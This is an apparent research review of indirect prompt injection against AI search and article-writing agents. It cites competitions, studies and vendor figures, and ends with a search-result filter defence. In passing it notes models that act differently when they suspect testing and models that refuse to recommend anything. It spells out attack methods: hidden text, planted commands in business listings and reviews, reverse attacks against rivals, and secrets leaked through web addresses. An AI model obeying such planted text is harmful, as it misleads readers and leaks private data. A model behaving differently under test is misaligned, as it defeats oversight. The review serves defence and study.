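On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to AI-generated answers in its search results. The change extended existing rules and added no new ones (PPC Land, 2026). Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search, and Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* says that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into those answers. Germain's false ranking of hot-dog eaters seems to fit the new wording, because he published it to change AI systems' answers. The wording less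 clearly covers a firm that ranks itself first in its own list of the best plumbers, and Google's policy gives no such example.

The policy covers many of the methods attackers use to plant text, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It bans white text on a white background, text positioned off-screen, pages that show search engines different content from what visitors see, and expired domains bought mainly for their ranking. It also covers false contact details for a business and spam files on hosting services, like the PDFs that ZeroFox found on a university site. No specific rule covers visible text addressed to AI assistants, so such text breaks only the general rule.

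That general rule covers only AI responses in Google Search, so it doesn't clearly apply to an instruction that a plumber writes for ChatGPT or for a publisher's own agent. The ban on hidden text is similarly narrow, describing text that is there "solely to manipulate search engines". But Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, so it has room to interpret both rules broadly.

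Microsoft's rules for its search engine Bing are more explicit. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports that in 2024 Microsoft told site owners not to plant prompt injection attacks on the language models that Bing uses, and warned that it could demote or delist their sites. In February 2026, Microsoft expanded this brief rule into a full section called "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation". According to Search Engine Journal, the new guidelines also cover Copilot and the service that supplies Bing results to other AI systems, and they treat text engineered to trigger AI citations as abuse. Bing's rules are therefore the closest match to the threat, although they too refer to models that Bing and Copilot use.

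The written rules don't show how well either company enforces them. Zscaler found fake software documentation with a hidden off-screen block, which Google's policy describes as abuse. The site still ranked near the top of at least one search engine's results for the name of its invented library. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, which helps honest publishers but can also help an attacker who gets text onto a respected site.

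A search penalty affects only the results of the company that imposes it. If Google delists the plumber's page, an agent may still find it through another search engine or the website link on his Google listing. When Google deletes a review, however, it removes the text at its source, and only existing copies remain.

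## How often models follow planted instructions

Once a planted instruction reaches the prompt, the danger depends on the compliance rate, which is the share of runs in which the model follows the instruction. Published rates range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes within one study. They vary with the model, the software around it, the task, and the design of the test. A demand for random numbers on a page about plumbing is a much weaker attack than text that someone has rewritten fifty times while testing it on the same model. A tester who allows a hundred attempts and counts the attack as successful if any of them works will report a higher rate than one who allows a single attempt.

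Researchers also count different things. Zscaler's finding that four of 26 models paid a fake licence fee is a share of models, while the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain-text pages is a share of runs.

### One planted page among real search results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a situation close to that of a writing agent. Language models wrote its 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful output, advertising, bias and misinformation. Each case has a harmless question and one unreliable web page. The test software added that page to the five real results of the agent's first search, and later searches returned only real pages. Another model judged whether the answer showed the intended harm. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements more than 95% of the time.

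The team tested three agent designs. The simplest used a fixed search, in which the software looked up the user's exact question and gave the model the results. In the second, the model chose its own searches. The third was a deep research agent, which investigates a question at greater length. The table shows how often the planted page succeeded for some of the 17 models.

| Model | Instructions: fixed search | Instructions: model searches | Instructions: deep research | Misinformation: fixed search | Misinformation: model searches | Misinformation: deep research |
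|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 0.0% | – | 35.6% | 8.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 2.8% | – | 18.1% | 10.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 21.1% | – | 92.8% | 83.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 69.3% | 8.9% | 75.0% | 76.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.9% | 79.4% | 9.4% | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 64.4% |

The software can matter as much as the model. For the three models with deep research figures, the average rate for planted instructions fell from 85% with a fixed search to 11% with deep research, while the average for misinformation fell only from 89% to 60%. Dong and colleagues credit the longer designs with checking sources against each other and searching again when those sources conflict. This helps less against a false claim that the real pages don't address.

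The advertising cases most closely resemble a plumber promoting himself. Averaged over all 17 models, these attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time with a fixed search and 45.1% when the model ran the searches. Success rates also rose when the agent received fewer search results, so the risk is higher for an article about a small town with only a few relevant pages.

The team's case selection pushes these figures up. It kept a case only if the planted page misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the harm didn't occur without the page. The rates therefore measure how often attacks that already work on a weak model also work on others. Attacks succeeded even more often in cases selected against the stronger GPT-5-mini. The test design also pushes the figures down, because each agent saw only one planted page, which nobody had tailored to that agent or tried to make especially persuasive. The models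 date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to test what happens when people study a model's answers and try again, which fixed test pages can't show. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and had support from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

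The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent read, such as a message, a customer review or a comment in a code file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

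Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool use had the highest rate, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

These percentages depend heavily on which attempts the organisers counted. The overall rate is 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judgement. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it only if the reply seemed promising.

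Counting only attacks that stay hidden also lowers the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the other conditions in only about half of those. Opus 4.5's reply met them in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so counting harmful actions alone would have roughly quadrupled its rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest, whose platform counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task, but the paper's main results count any attack that achieved the attacker's aim.

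The stricter counts are more useful for the plumbing article. An editor will reject a draft that is obviously broken or mentions a strange instruction, but may approve a normal article with one undeserved recommendation.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A plumber who plants instructions online usually can't see a publisher's prompt or the other pages included in it. But he needs much less from the agent, since a favourable sentence is enough.

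The team later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a publisher uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on a strong one, although 44 attacks is a small sample. One group of near-identical attack texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

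These models are now about a year old, and Gray Swan has run further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### How a 1% rate grows

The chance that a model follows planted instructions at least once grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

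Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over many tasks, where attacks have a 10% chance of success per attempt on one task in ten and never work on the other nine. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on the weak ones. The share of tasks with at least one success is then about 10%, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

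Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent, and the gap was much larger after a hundred attempts than after ten. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

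Attackers can succeed more often by learning from earlier attempts. They can improve wording that nearly worked and reuse wording that did. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 may therefore fail half the time when the successful attack is repeated.

A plumber who plants instructions on his own web page can test them privately before publishing. He can set up an agent with a commercial model, give it his page along with his competitors' pages, and revise the text until the agent's draft recommends him. No platform sees his failed attempts, whereas a moderator would see the rejected reviews of someone trying to post a fake one. Because he publishes only the version that worked, the success rate after many attempts is a better guide to the risk he poses than the rate for a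 single attempt, though his private test can only approximate the publisher's system.

### Figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Of the three companies, Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, in the system cards that accompany its models. One of its tests puts the model in 129 browser environments, where an automated attacker adapts to what the model does. The table below combines figures from Anthropic, the technology news site VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

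| Model | Rate per attempt | Rate after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% with extended thinking, 4.30% without (browser test) | 2.0% after 15 (Gray Swan test) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% with extended thinking, 17.8% without (browser test) | 5.5% after 15 (Gray Swan test) |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3.7% (known attacks through connectors) | None published |
| Gemini 3 | None published | None published |

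The browser rates are for the models alone, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did better than either Opus model. Its rate was 0.93% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and 1.01% without. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 much more vulnerable and Opus 5 slightly less vulnerable, so a developer can't assume that more reasoning makes an agent safer.

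For Opus 4.8, one attempt in the browser test succeeded more often than 15 attempts in Gray Swan's. The tests use different attacks and tasks, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of a test's difficulty. Results for the same model can also differ sharply between tasks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

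The Decoder reports that Opus 5, with its safeguards on, had no failures in the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is even weaker evidence about kinds of attack that Anthropic didn't include.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Their output more often expressed suspicion of being tested than that of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their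 behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model follows planted instructions less often when it detects signs of a test, its compliance rate on real web pages could be higher than the published one.

OpenAI gave one figure for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963, which the table converts into a failure rate. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison lists 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4. The score covers known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's adaptive browser test. Google's model card for Gemini 3 discusses prompt injection but gives no rate. The nearest substitute is a test by Dziemian and colleagues, whose collection of successful attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

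None of these company figures measures whether a planted instruction can slant an article. Browser tests mostly cover agents that can click, send messages and buy things. A model trained to refuse an unexpected payment may still follow a suggestion about which plumber to list first.

### A provider that describes its own product

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker much like the plumber. This attacker, called the provider, is an outside business that controls only the text attached to its own product. It can't change the facts in the product's public record, the rival products, the agent's tools or the user's private information.

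A personal assistant running on GPT-5 helped a user choose among three products, such as grocery memberships. Another language model played the user and could accept or reject the recommendation. The team ran 144 combinations of task, user and product quality for each of six simulated users. In a third of the combinations, the provider's product was worse than its rivals in quality and cost, although it always met the user's basic requirements.

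The planted instruction was to keep the provider's product as the main recommendation, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. It contained no private information, because the assistant could look that up itself. The team compared the instruction with neutral text in three existing test environments for assistants that offer help without being asked. The table gives averages over the six simulated users.

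| Environment | Recommended, neutral text | Recommended, planted instruction | Accepted, neutral text | Accepted, planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The increase matters more than the final rate, since the provider's product was sometimes the best choice anyway. In one PARE case where it was not, the assistant listed the product's weaknesses and recommended a rival when given neutral text. When the text contained the planted instruction, the assistant recommended the weaker product and the user accepted, although the product's record had not improved.

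A writing agent usually knows little about individual readers, so the most relevant result comes from an instruction that only promoted the product. With GPT-5 also playing the user, this instruction raised recommendations of the product from 43.1% to 81.3% in PARE, from 49.3% to 81.3% in TGL, and from 38.9% to 59.7% in ProPerSim. In PARE, recommendations of either rival fell from 47.2% to 2.1%, so promoting one firm can nearly eliminate recommendations of its rivals even if the text never attacks them.

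The test closely resembles a business listing in one respect. A plumber is allowed to write his own description and, like the provider, can keep all the facts true while telling the agent what to do with them. But Wang and colleagues put their instructions in text that no moderator had checked. Their printed example for this test is disguised as a notice from the platform and is more than 1,000 characters long. That is too long for Google's 750-character business description, though the part that only promotes the product would fit. Customers and competitors could also see it on a public listing.

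The task also differs, because the assistant had to choose one product from three, while an article can include ten plumbers and draw on reviews and other websites. Everything in the test was synthetic, including the users, and the main results come from one assistant model. The study supports the claim that a provider's text can redirect a recommendation once the agent reads it, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to map listings.

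In *SafeSearch*, by contrast, GPT-5 followed none of the planted instructions when it ran its own searches. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to one cause, but a planted request to recommend a product may be harder to detect as an attack because it fits naturally into a task about choosing one.

### What training teaches a model

Developers train models to resist injection by putting commands into search results, emails and other outside text, and rewarding the model for finishing the user's task without obeying them. They want it to learn that outside text has no authority, whatever it says. The model may instead learn to distrust particular features, such as orders to forget earlier instructions or requests unrelated to the task. Both lessons earn the reward in training, and they lead to different behaviour only when a planted request looks ordinary.

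The evidence suggests that models learn at least some of the narrower lesson. Ye and colleagues found that models internally represented outside text as user text when it was written like a user's message, regardless of its label. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding scenarios had lower attack rates because they resembled the models' safety training. The competition also included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection, and it belonged to the group of open models that were generally less robust.

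Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared explicit commands with less obvious manipulation. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with planted ones. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

| What the attacker planted | Average success rate |
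|---|---|
| Hidden commands to the agent | 0.3% |
| The same hiding places, with false statements instead | 2.4% |
| A search snippet that makes a claim the page doesn't contain | 1.2% |
| One page that imitates an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

The hidden commands succeeded in two of 572 runs. Hidden false statements succeeded in 14, but eight of those came from Gemini 3 Flash, so that difference alone is weak evidence that false statements work better. A single page with false authority succeeded much more often than the hidden commands, though its text was visible, which could also explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 21.2% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

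A model can learn to reject obvious commands with few mistakes because genuine business descriptions rarely contain them. Subtle requests are harder to recognize. "Mention that the firm answers calls at night" is legitimate when it comes from an editor but planted when it appears in the firm's listing, so the model has to judge who is entitled to direct the article, and it can't do that from the wording alone. The fact may also be true and useful to readers, and a good writer might include it without being asked. Even a person labelling training examples might therefore struggle to say whether a model that mentioned night calls was obeying the listing or just using it as a source.

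A model that can recognise unreliable pages when asked can still repeat their content when writing. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check search results for unreliable pages, and it caught 44.2% of the planted ones, mostly because those pages made little effort to look genuine. When the same model worked as a search agent, it still repeated content from bad sources in most of its answers.

Training a model to be more suspicious can make it reject legitimate products and businesses. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, about software add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine agent program OpenClaw in eight of ten cases with no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases where several planted pages agreed. A writing agent as wary as Claude was in that test might leave out an honest new plumber with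 only a few reviews.

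## What planted text does to the finished article

Planted text can make an article on local plumbers praise one firm undeservedly, omit or defame a rival, give a false phone number or link, or cite a source the attacker wanted. It can also turn the draft into a refusal or nonsense. If the agent has access to a publisher's internal files, planted text can make it leak them. In one experiment, an instruction to recommend a product made some models almost stop recommending it.

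### Undeserved praise and forced citations

Zhang and colleagues asked Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. In the search snippet of a Reddit thread, they planted a 12-word sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a restaurant they had invented. The clean report had recommended Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. The altered report still praised Matt's El Rancho, but it also called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the thread, so a reader would have no reason to doubt Sol Azteca more than Matt's El Rancho.

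The agents named some invented businesses more often than others. When the planted text reached Co-STORM, the agent named an invented brunch spot in 89% of reports and an invented roadside assistance service in 67%, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM's rates were 70%, 100% and 0% respectively. These figures are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions. The team suspects that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. It is normal for a local firm, such as a plumber, to be unknown outside its town, so an unfamiliar name is little reason for suspicion.

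An attacker may also want a citation, which can send readers to a page even if the article never names the business. When the team altered one page per topic, Co-STORM cited that page in 61% of all reports but named the promoted business in 31%. The gap was smaller for STORM (55% and 37%) and OmniThink (34% and 22%).

Earlier work found similar effects in commercial search assistants. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr published web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Copilot recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers. With a hidden instruction on its page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The pages ranked too low for a normal search to find them, so the researchers told Copilot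 to search their site. The result therefore shows the effect of a page only after Copilot has retrieved it, and Microsoft has since changed the product.

In another test, which used an ordinary search, researchers added a footnote to their group's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group. Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity both repeated the claim and often didn't cite the group's main website, although it was the top search result.

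Companies have also tried to influence which sources an assistant cites in future. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to promote themselves through an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. A typical link sits behind a "Summarize with AI" button and opens the assistant with a prepared request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

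If an editor clicks such a button and the assistant saves the note, it could slant later articles even when none of their sources contains planted text, so checking those sources wouldn't reveal the problem. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools make the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many changed a recommendation. It also says that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer work.

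### A rival left out or defamed

An attacker can remove competitors from an AI's answer without touching their pages. Nestaas and colleagues built several fictional news sites and a separate page with an instruction to promote one site and leave out the rest. Copilot followed the instruction in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% when a product's own page contained the instruction. In 80% of the successful cases, its answer didn't mention the page with the instruction, so a reader who checked the citations would not have found the cause.

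The attack worked best when the instruction was on the last page Copilot read. A plumber might therefore not need to outrank his competitors, as long as his page is among the results the agent reads. This finding comes from one product in 2024, and other agents may order their sources differently.

Promotion alone can also crowd out rivals, as Wang and colleagues found with their shopping assistant. Defamation may not need an instruction either. Nestaas and colleagues had models choose between competing plugins (add-on programs) and found that wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors could change the choice. A false complaint about a plumber could influence an article in the same way, and the publisher would add to the harm by repeating the accusation to its readers.

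Attackers may also be able to use photos. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a photo of a toy watch made of candy, subtly altered so that an AI system processed it like a photo of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. The same method can make a competitor's product look worse. Customers can add photos to a business listing, but those photos can affect the article only if the writing agent processes them.

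If planted instructions work, every business has a reason to use them. Nestaas and colleagues tested this by asking search assistants to choose among four products while varying how many of the product pages contained an attack. Adding an attack to a product's page helped that product regardless of how many other pages contained one, but all the products lost recommendations as attacks became more common. When several pages contained attacks, Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

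### Instructions that backfire

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, found that a single attack can also hurt the product it promotes. The test used 40 Korean-language documents, mostly blog reviews, about wireless earbuds from nine brands. Four of the documents were about the target, a little-known Edifier model. Paeng altered one of these four, a blog review, then put all 40 documents into the prompt and asked the model to name the two products it most recommended.

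The planted instruction told the model three times that it must recommend the Edifier earbuds, and made the review about 10% longer. Paeng also tested a version that replaced the instruction with emotional praise, claims to be up to date, and a false number-one ranking. A third version combined both and tripled the review's original length. Paeng ran 100 trials per version on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 50 on each of the other two models. The table shows how often each model put the Edifier earbuds in its top two.

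| Model | Original review | Persuasive claims only | Instruction only | Both, in a longer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 17% to 40% and cut Opus's from 54% to 8%. The rate also rose for three newer GPT models, which were tested with the instruction in a longer review. GPT-5.4's, for example, rose from 24% to 82%. The Claude models never refused to answer, but recommended better-known products such as Apple's AirPods instead. They had little room to add a warning because they had to reply in a fixed data format. A model writing an article might add one.

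Paeng concludes that Opus penalised the whole Edifier brand, including the three unaltered documents, rather than just ignoring the suspicious review. When Paeng replaced that review with one of Sennheiser earbuds, leaving three Edifier documents, Opus recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of trials. It recommended them in 0% of trials when the review contained both the instruction and the persuasive claims, so the altered review hurt Edifier more than having no review.

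The 28% is also higher than the 8% for the instruction alone (14 recommendations against four, in 50 trials each). But the same comparison gives little support for a brand-wide penalty in Sonnet. Sonnet recommended the earbuds in 8% of trials both without the review and with the instruction, so it may have ignored the altered review. Its 2% for the combined version is one recommendation in 50, too close to four in 50 to show a real difference.

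Results for other brands were mixed. The combined version lowered Opus's rate for Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. Its rate for Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance. Haiku's rates rose for all three brands. When Paeng altered an Apple review, Opus's rate for Edifier fell only from 54% to 46%, which could also be chance. This suggests that Opus didn't give less weight to every document.

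In a further test, the models had to check each document for planted instructions before ranking the products. Opus found the instruction every time and wrote in 96% of trials that it would judge the earbuds fairly, but it recommended them in only 4%. Telling Opus to judge by specifications such as battery life and price raised the rate to only 36%. A model's statement that it will disregard a planted instruction is therefore weak evidence that the instruction hasn't affected its draft.

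These results suggest that the plumber who wants to come first would probably do better by exaggerating than by planting an instruction. He usually can't tell which model a publisher uses. If the earbud results applied to him, planting an instruction would gain him 23 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and lose him 46 with Opus, so he would break even only if GPT-4o-mini wrote two articles for every one by Opus. Persuasive claims without an instruction raised the rate for all four models, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance.

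### How a rival could use the backfire

The models in Paeng's test could not identify who had altered the review, so the result would have been the same if an Edifier competitor had planted the instruction. Paeng calls this a reverse attack, in which someone plants an instruction to recommend a competitor so that the model drops that competitor.

Business listings make this plausible because strangers can write on them. A rival can't edit another plumber's website, but he can post a five-star review on that plumber's listing and include a crude command telling AI systems to recommend the plumber. The owner might not report the review, since it looks like praise from an overenthusiastic customer. Software that looks for groups of fake reviews would have only one review to examine.

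Suggested edits are a less convenient way to plant instructions because most fields hold little text. A few extra words in a business name might be enough, but Paeng didn't test an instruction that short.

The attacker also needs the model to recognise the text as an attack, but moderators and phrase filters are more likely to catch such text. A polite request might stay online longer but fail to trigger the penalty. If the publisher uses a model that behaves like GPT-4o-mini, the attacker would end up promoting his competitor.

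Paeng describes the reverse attack as a technical possibility, and the evidence doesn't support more than that. The study is a workshop paper by one author, who put documents into the prompt instead of using live search and included no real business listings. The models had to choose two products, whereas an article on plumbers might list ten. A brand-wide penalty is also only one explanation for the result. Opus may have reacted to the brand name appearing near suspicious words, without judging whether the brand was trustworthy.

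### Dangerous advice and ruined drafts

An agent may copy a false phone number into an article, as AI assistants did with the fake airline numbers, and a reader who calls it may reach a scammer.

Planted text that promotes an invented product can be just as dangerous. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their work, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said people were already attempting similar attacks, and changed how they moderated. The team then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, with planted text promoting a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) mentioned the compound. A reader who believed such a report might buy whatever a dishonest seller offered under that name.

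Refusals and nonsense do less harm if someone reads the draft. One page that Sewani found contained a false claim that its copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it, and an instruction to write a poem instead. An editor would throw out the poem, but might not notice if the agent had obeyed only the first part and left the page out of its research. A firm could use the same trick on a page it wants to keep out of comparisons, such as its price list.

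### Leaks from internal files

Some publishers may give their agents access to private material, such as interview notes, unpublished drafts or contracts. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker could use a web page to steal such material from an agent that can also read the web.

Researchers stored a secret in a mock company database and asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the secret, put it into a web address and open that address. The attacker's server would then record the secret as part of an ordinary page request. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* notes that the user would see no sign of the theft.

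The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each of 28 models, using 89 attack templates, each in 12 versions. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of attempts on xAI's Grok 4 and 29.1% on the next most vulnerable model. It never succeeded on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and the original templates worked better than most of the disguised versions.

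The team sent the agent directly to the page, so these rates apply only once an agent has read it. The agent also had no protection beyond the model's own training. The models are now at least a year old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection, so the rates are no guide to current products.

Attempts have continued since then, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google's researchers nor Forcepoint's found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Data theft was the least common aim among the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted.

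A content-writing agent that publishes automatically could also leak a secret by printing it in the article, without opening the attacker's web address. Rall and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why publication makes a summary riskier

Sewani argues that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk" and that the danger grows with what an AI system can do. He is right about immediate damage, since an agent without a payment tool can't transfer anyone's money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* follows his reasoning and says some of his examples, including a hidden sales pitch, "seem fairly innocuous".

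A hidden sales pitch that ends up in an article is a serious problem for the publisher. Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, says an attack on an AI system that only writes summaries can still lead to false information, missing facts and manipulated decisions. Sewani, who works for Forcepoint, says being able to silence an AI system is valuable to an attacker. Forcepoint later built a lab test to measure how hidden instructions change AI summaries of emails.

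Sewani's view makes sense for a private summary because the person who asked for it can compare it with the original page, and any mistake usually affects only that person. A published article passes the mistake on to readers who never used the agent and may not know that one wrote the article. A guide with a scammer's planted phone number that gets 300 visits a month would have 7,200 visits after two years. If 1% of those visits led to a call, the scammer would receive 72 calls.

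Search engines can also index the article, and other agents can then use it as a source. Like a platform's AI summary, the article usually contains only the effect of the planted instruction, such as a sentence calling one plumber the best in town. That sentence may seem more trustworthy than the planted text because it appears on a publisher's website rather than in an anonymous review.

The next agent may also count the listing and the article as two independent sources for the same false number, as it might with copied directory entries. No one has yet measured how often a published mistake spreads to later AI-written articles.

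### Edited drafts and automatic publishing

None of these experiments gave the drafts to an editor, so any comparison between editorial review and automatic publishing is an inference. Publishing automatically without checks removes the last of the five barriers between planted text and harm. In the earlier invented example, the editor stopped half of the harmful drafts, and about one article in 550 caused harm. Without the editor, about one in 280 would cause harm.

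An undeserved recommendation can leave the rest of the article almost unchanged, so an editor would catch it far less easily than nonsense. Zhang and colleagues compared altered reports with clean reports on the same question, using a similarity score on which identical texts score 1. The averages for the three agents were between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic.

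That comparison makes the altered reports look more normal than it should, because the pairs of clean reports answered different questions. A fairer baseline would compare two clean reports on the same question. Still, the scores are consistent with the Austin example, where the false recommendation appeared among ordinary restaurant advice.

Checking citations might not help either. If the planted sentence about Sol Azteca had been a real Reddit comment, an editor who followed the citation would have found it and might have concluded that it supported the article. Looking for the restaurant's address would have been more useful.

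An omission is even harder to catch, because the draft contains no false sentence to check. An editor who lives in the town might notice that a well-known plumber is missing, but someone who edits guides to hundreds of towns probably wouldn't. With automatic publishing, the omission may go unnoticed until the plumber reads the article and complains.

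## Defences the builder of an agent can use

The builder of a writing agent decides which pages reach the prompt, what form they arrive in, and what happens to the draft afterwards. The builder can't decide which reviews a map platform removes, and usually can't retrain the model to resist injection. Each decision the builder does control can help stop planted text, but each has a drawback, such as losing legitimate pages, using more computing power or taking up an editor's time. Most automatic methods are designed to detect planted instructions. A false phone number isn't an instruction, so nearly all of these methods miss it, and catching it usually requires a check on the draft.

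### Filtering search results

The filter in *SearchInject* sits between the search engine and the model. It takes the top 100 results and gives each page a risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the search engine's score for the page's relevance to the query. The abuse score a rises with signs of search spam, such as repeated query words and passages copied from other pages, and i rises when the wording resembles an instruction. The researchers fitted b and the β values to examples, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let signs of spam or instructions count differently on a page that ranks highly.

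The filter withholds any page that scores above a quarantine threshold. Using a separate group of queries, the researchers chose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while rejecting at most 0.5% of clean ones. This threshold was about 0.974, and it caught 80% of the planted pages in that group. When the filter withholds a page, the next acceptable result takes its place, so the model still gets ten pages unless the list runs out.

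A test of the filter used 300 queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, with four kinds of planted page added for each query. With keyword search and no filter, the planted page was among the top ten results in 94% of cases. The filter cut this to 16%, with almost no loss in ranking quality for clean pages. It produced similar falls with two other search methods.

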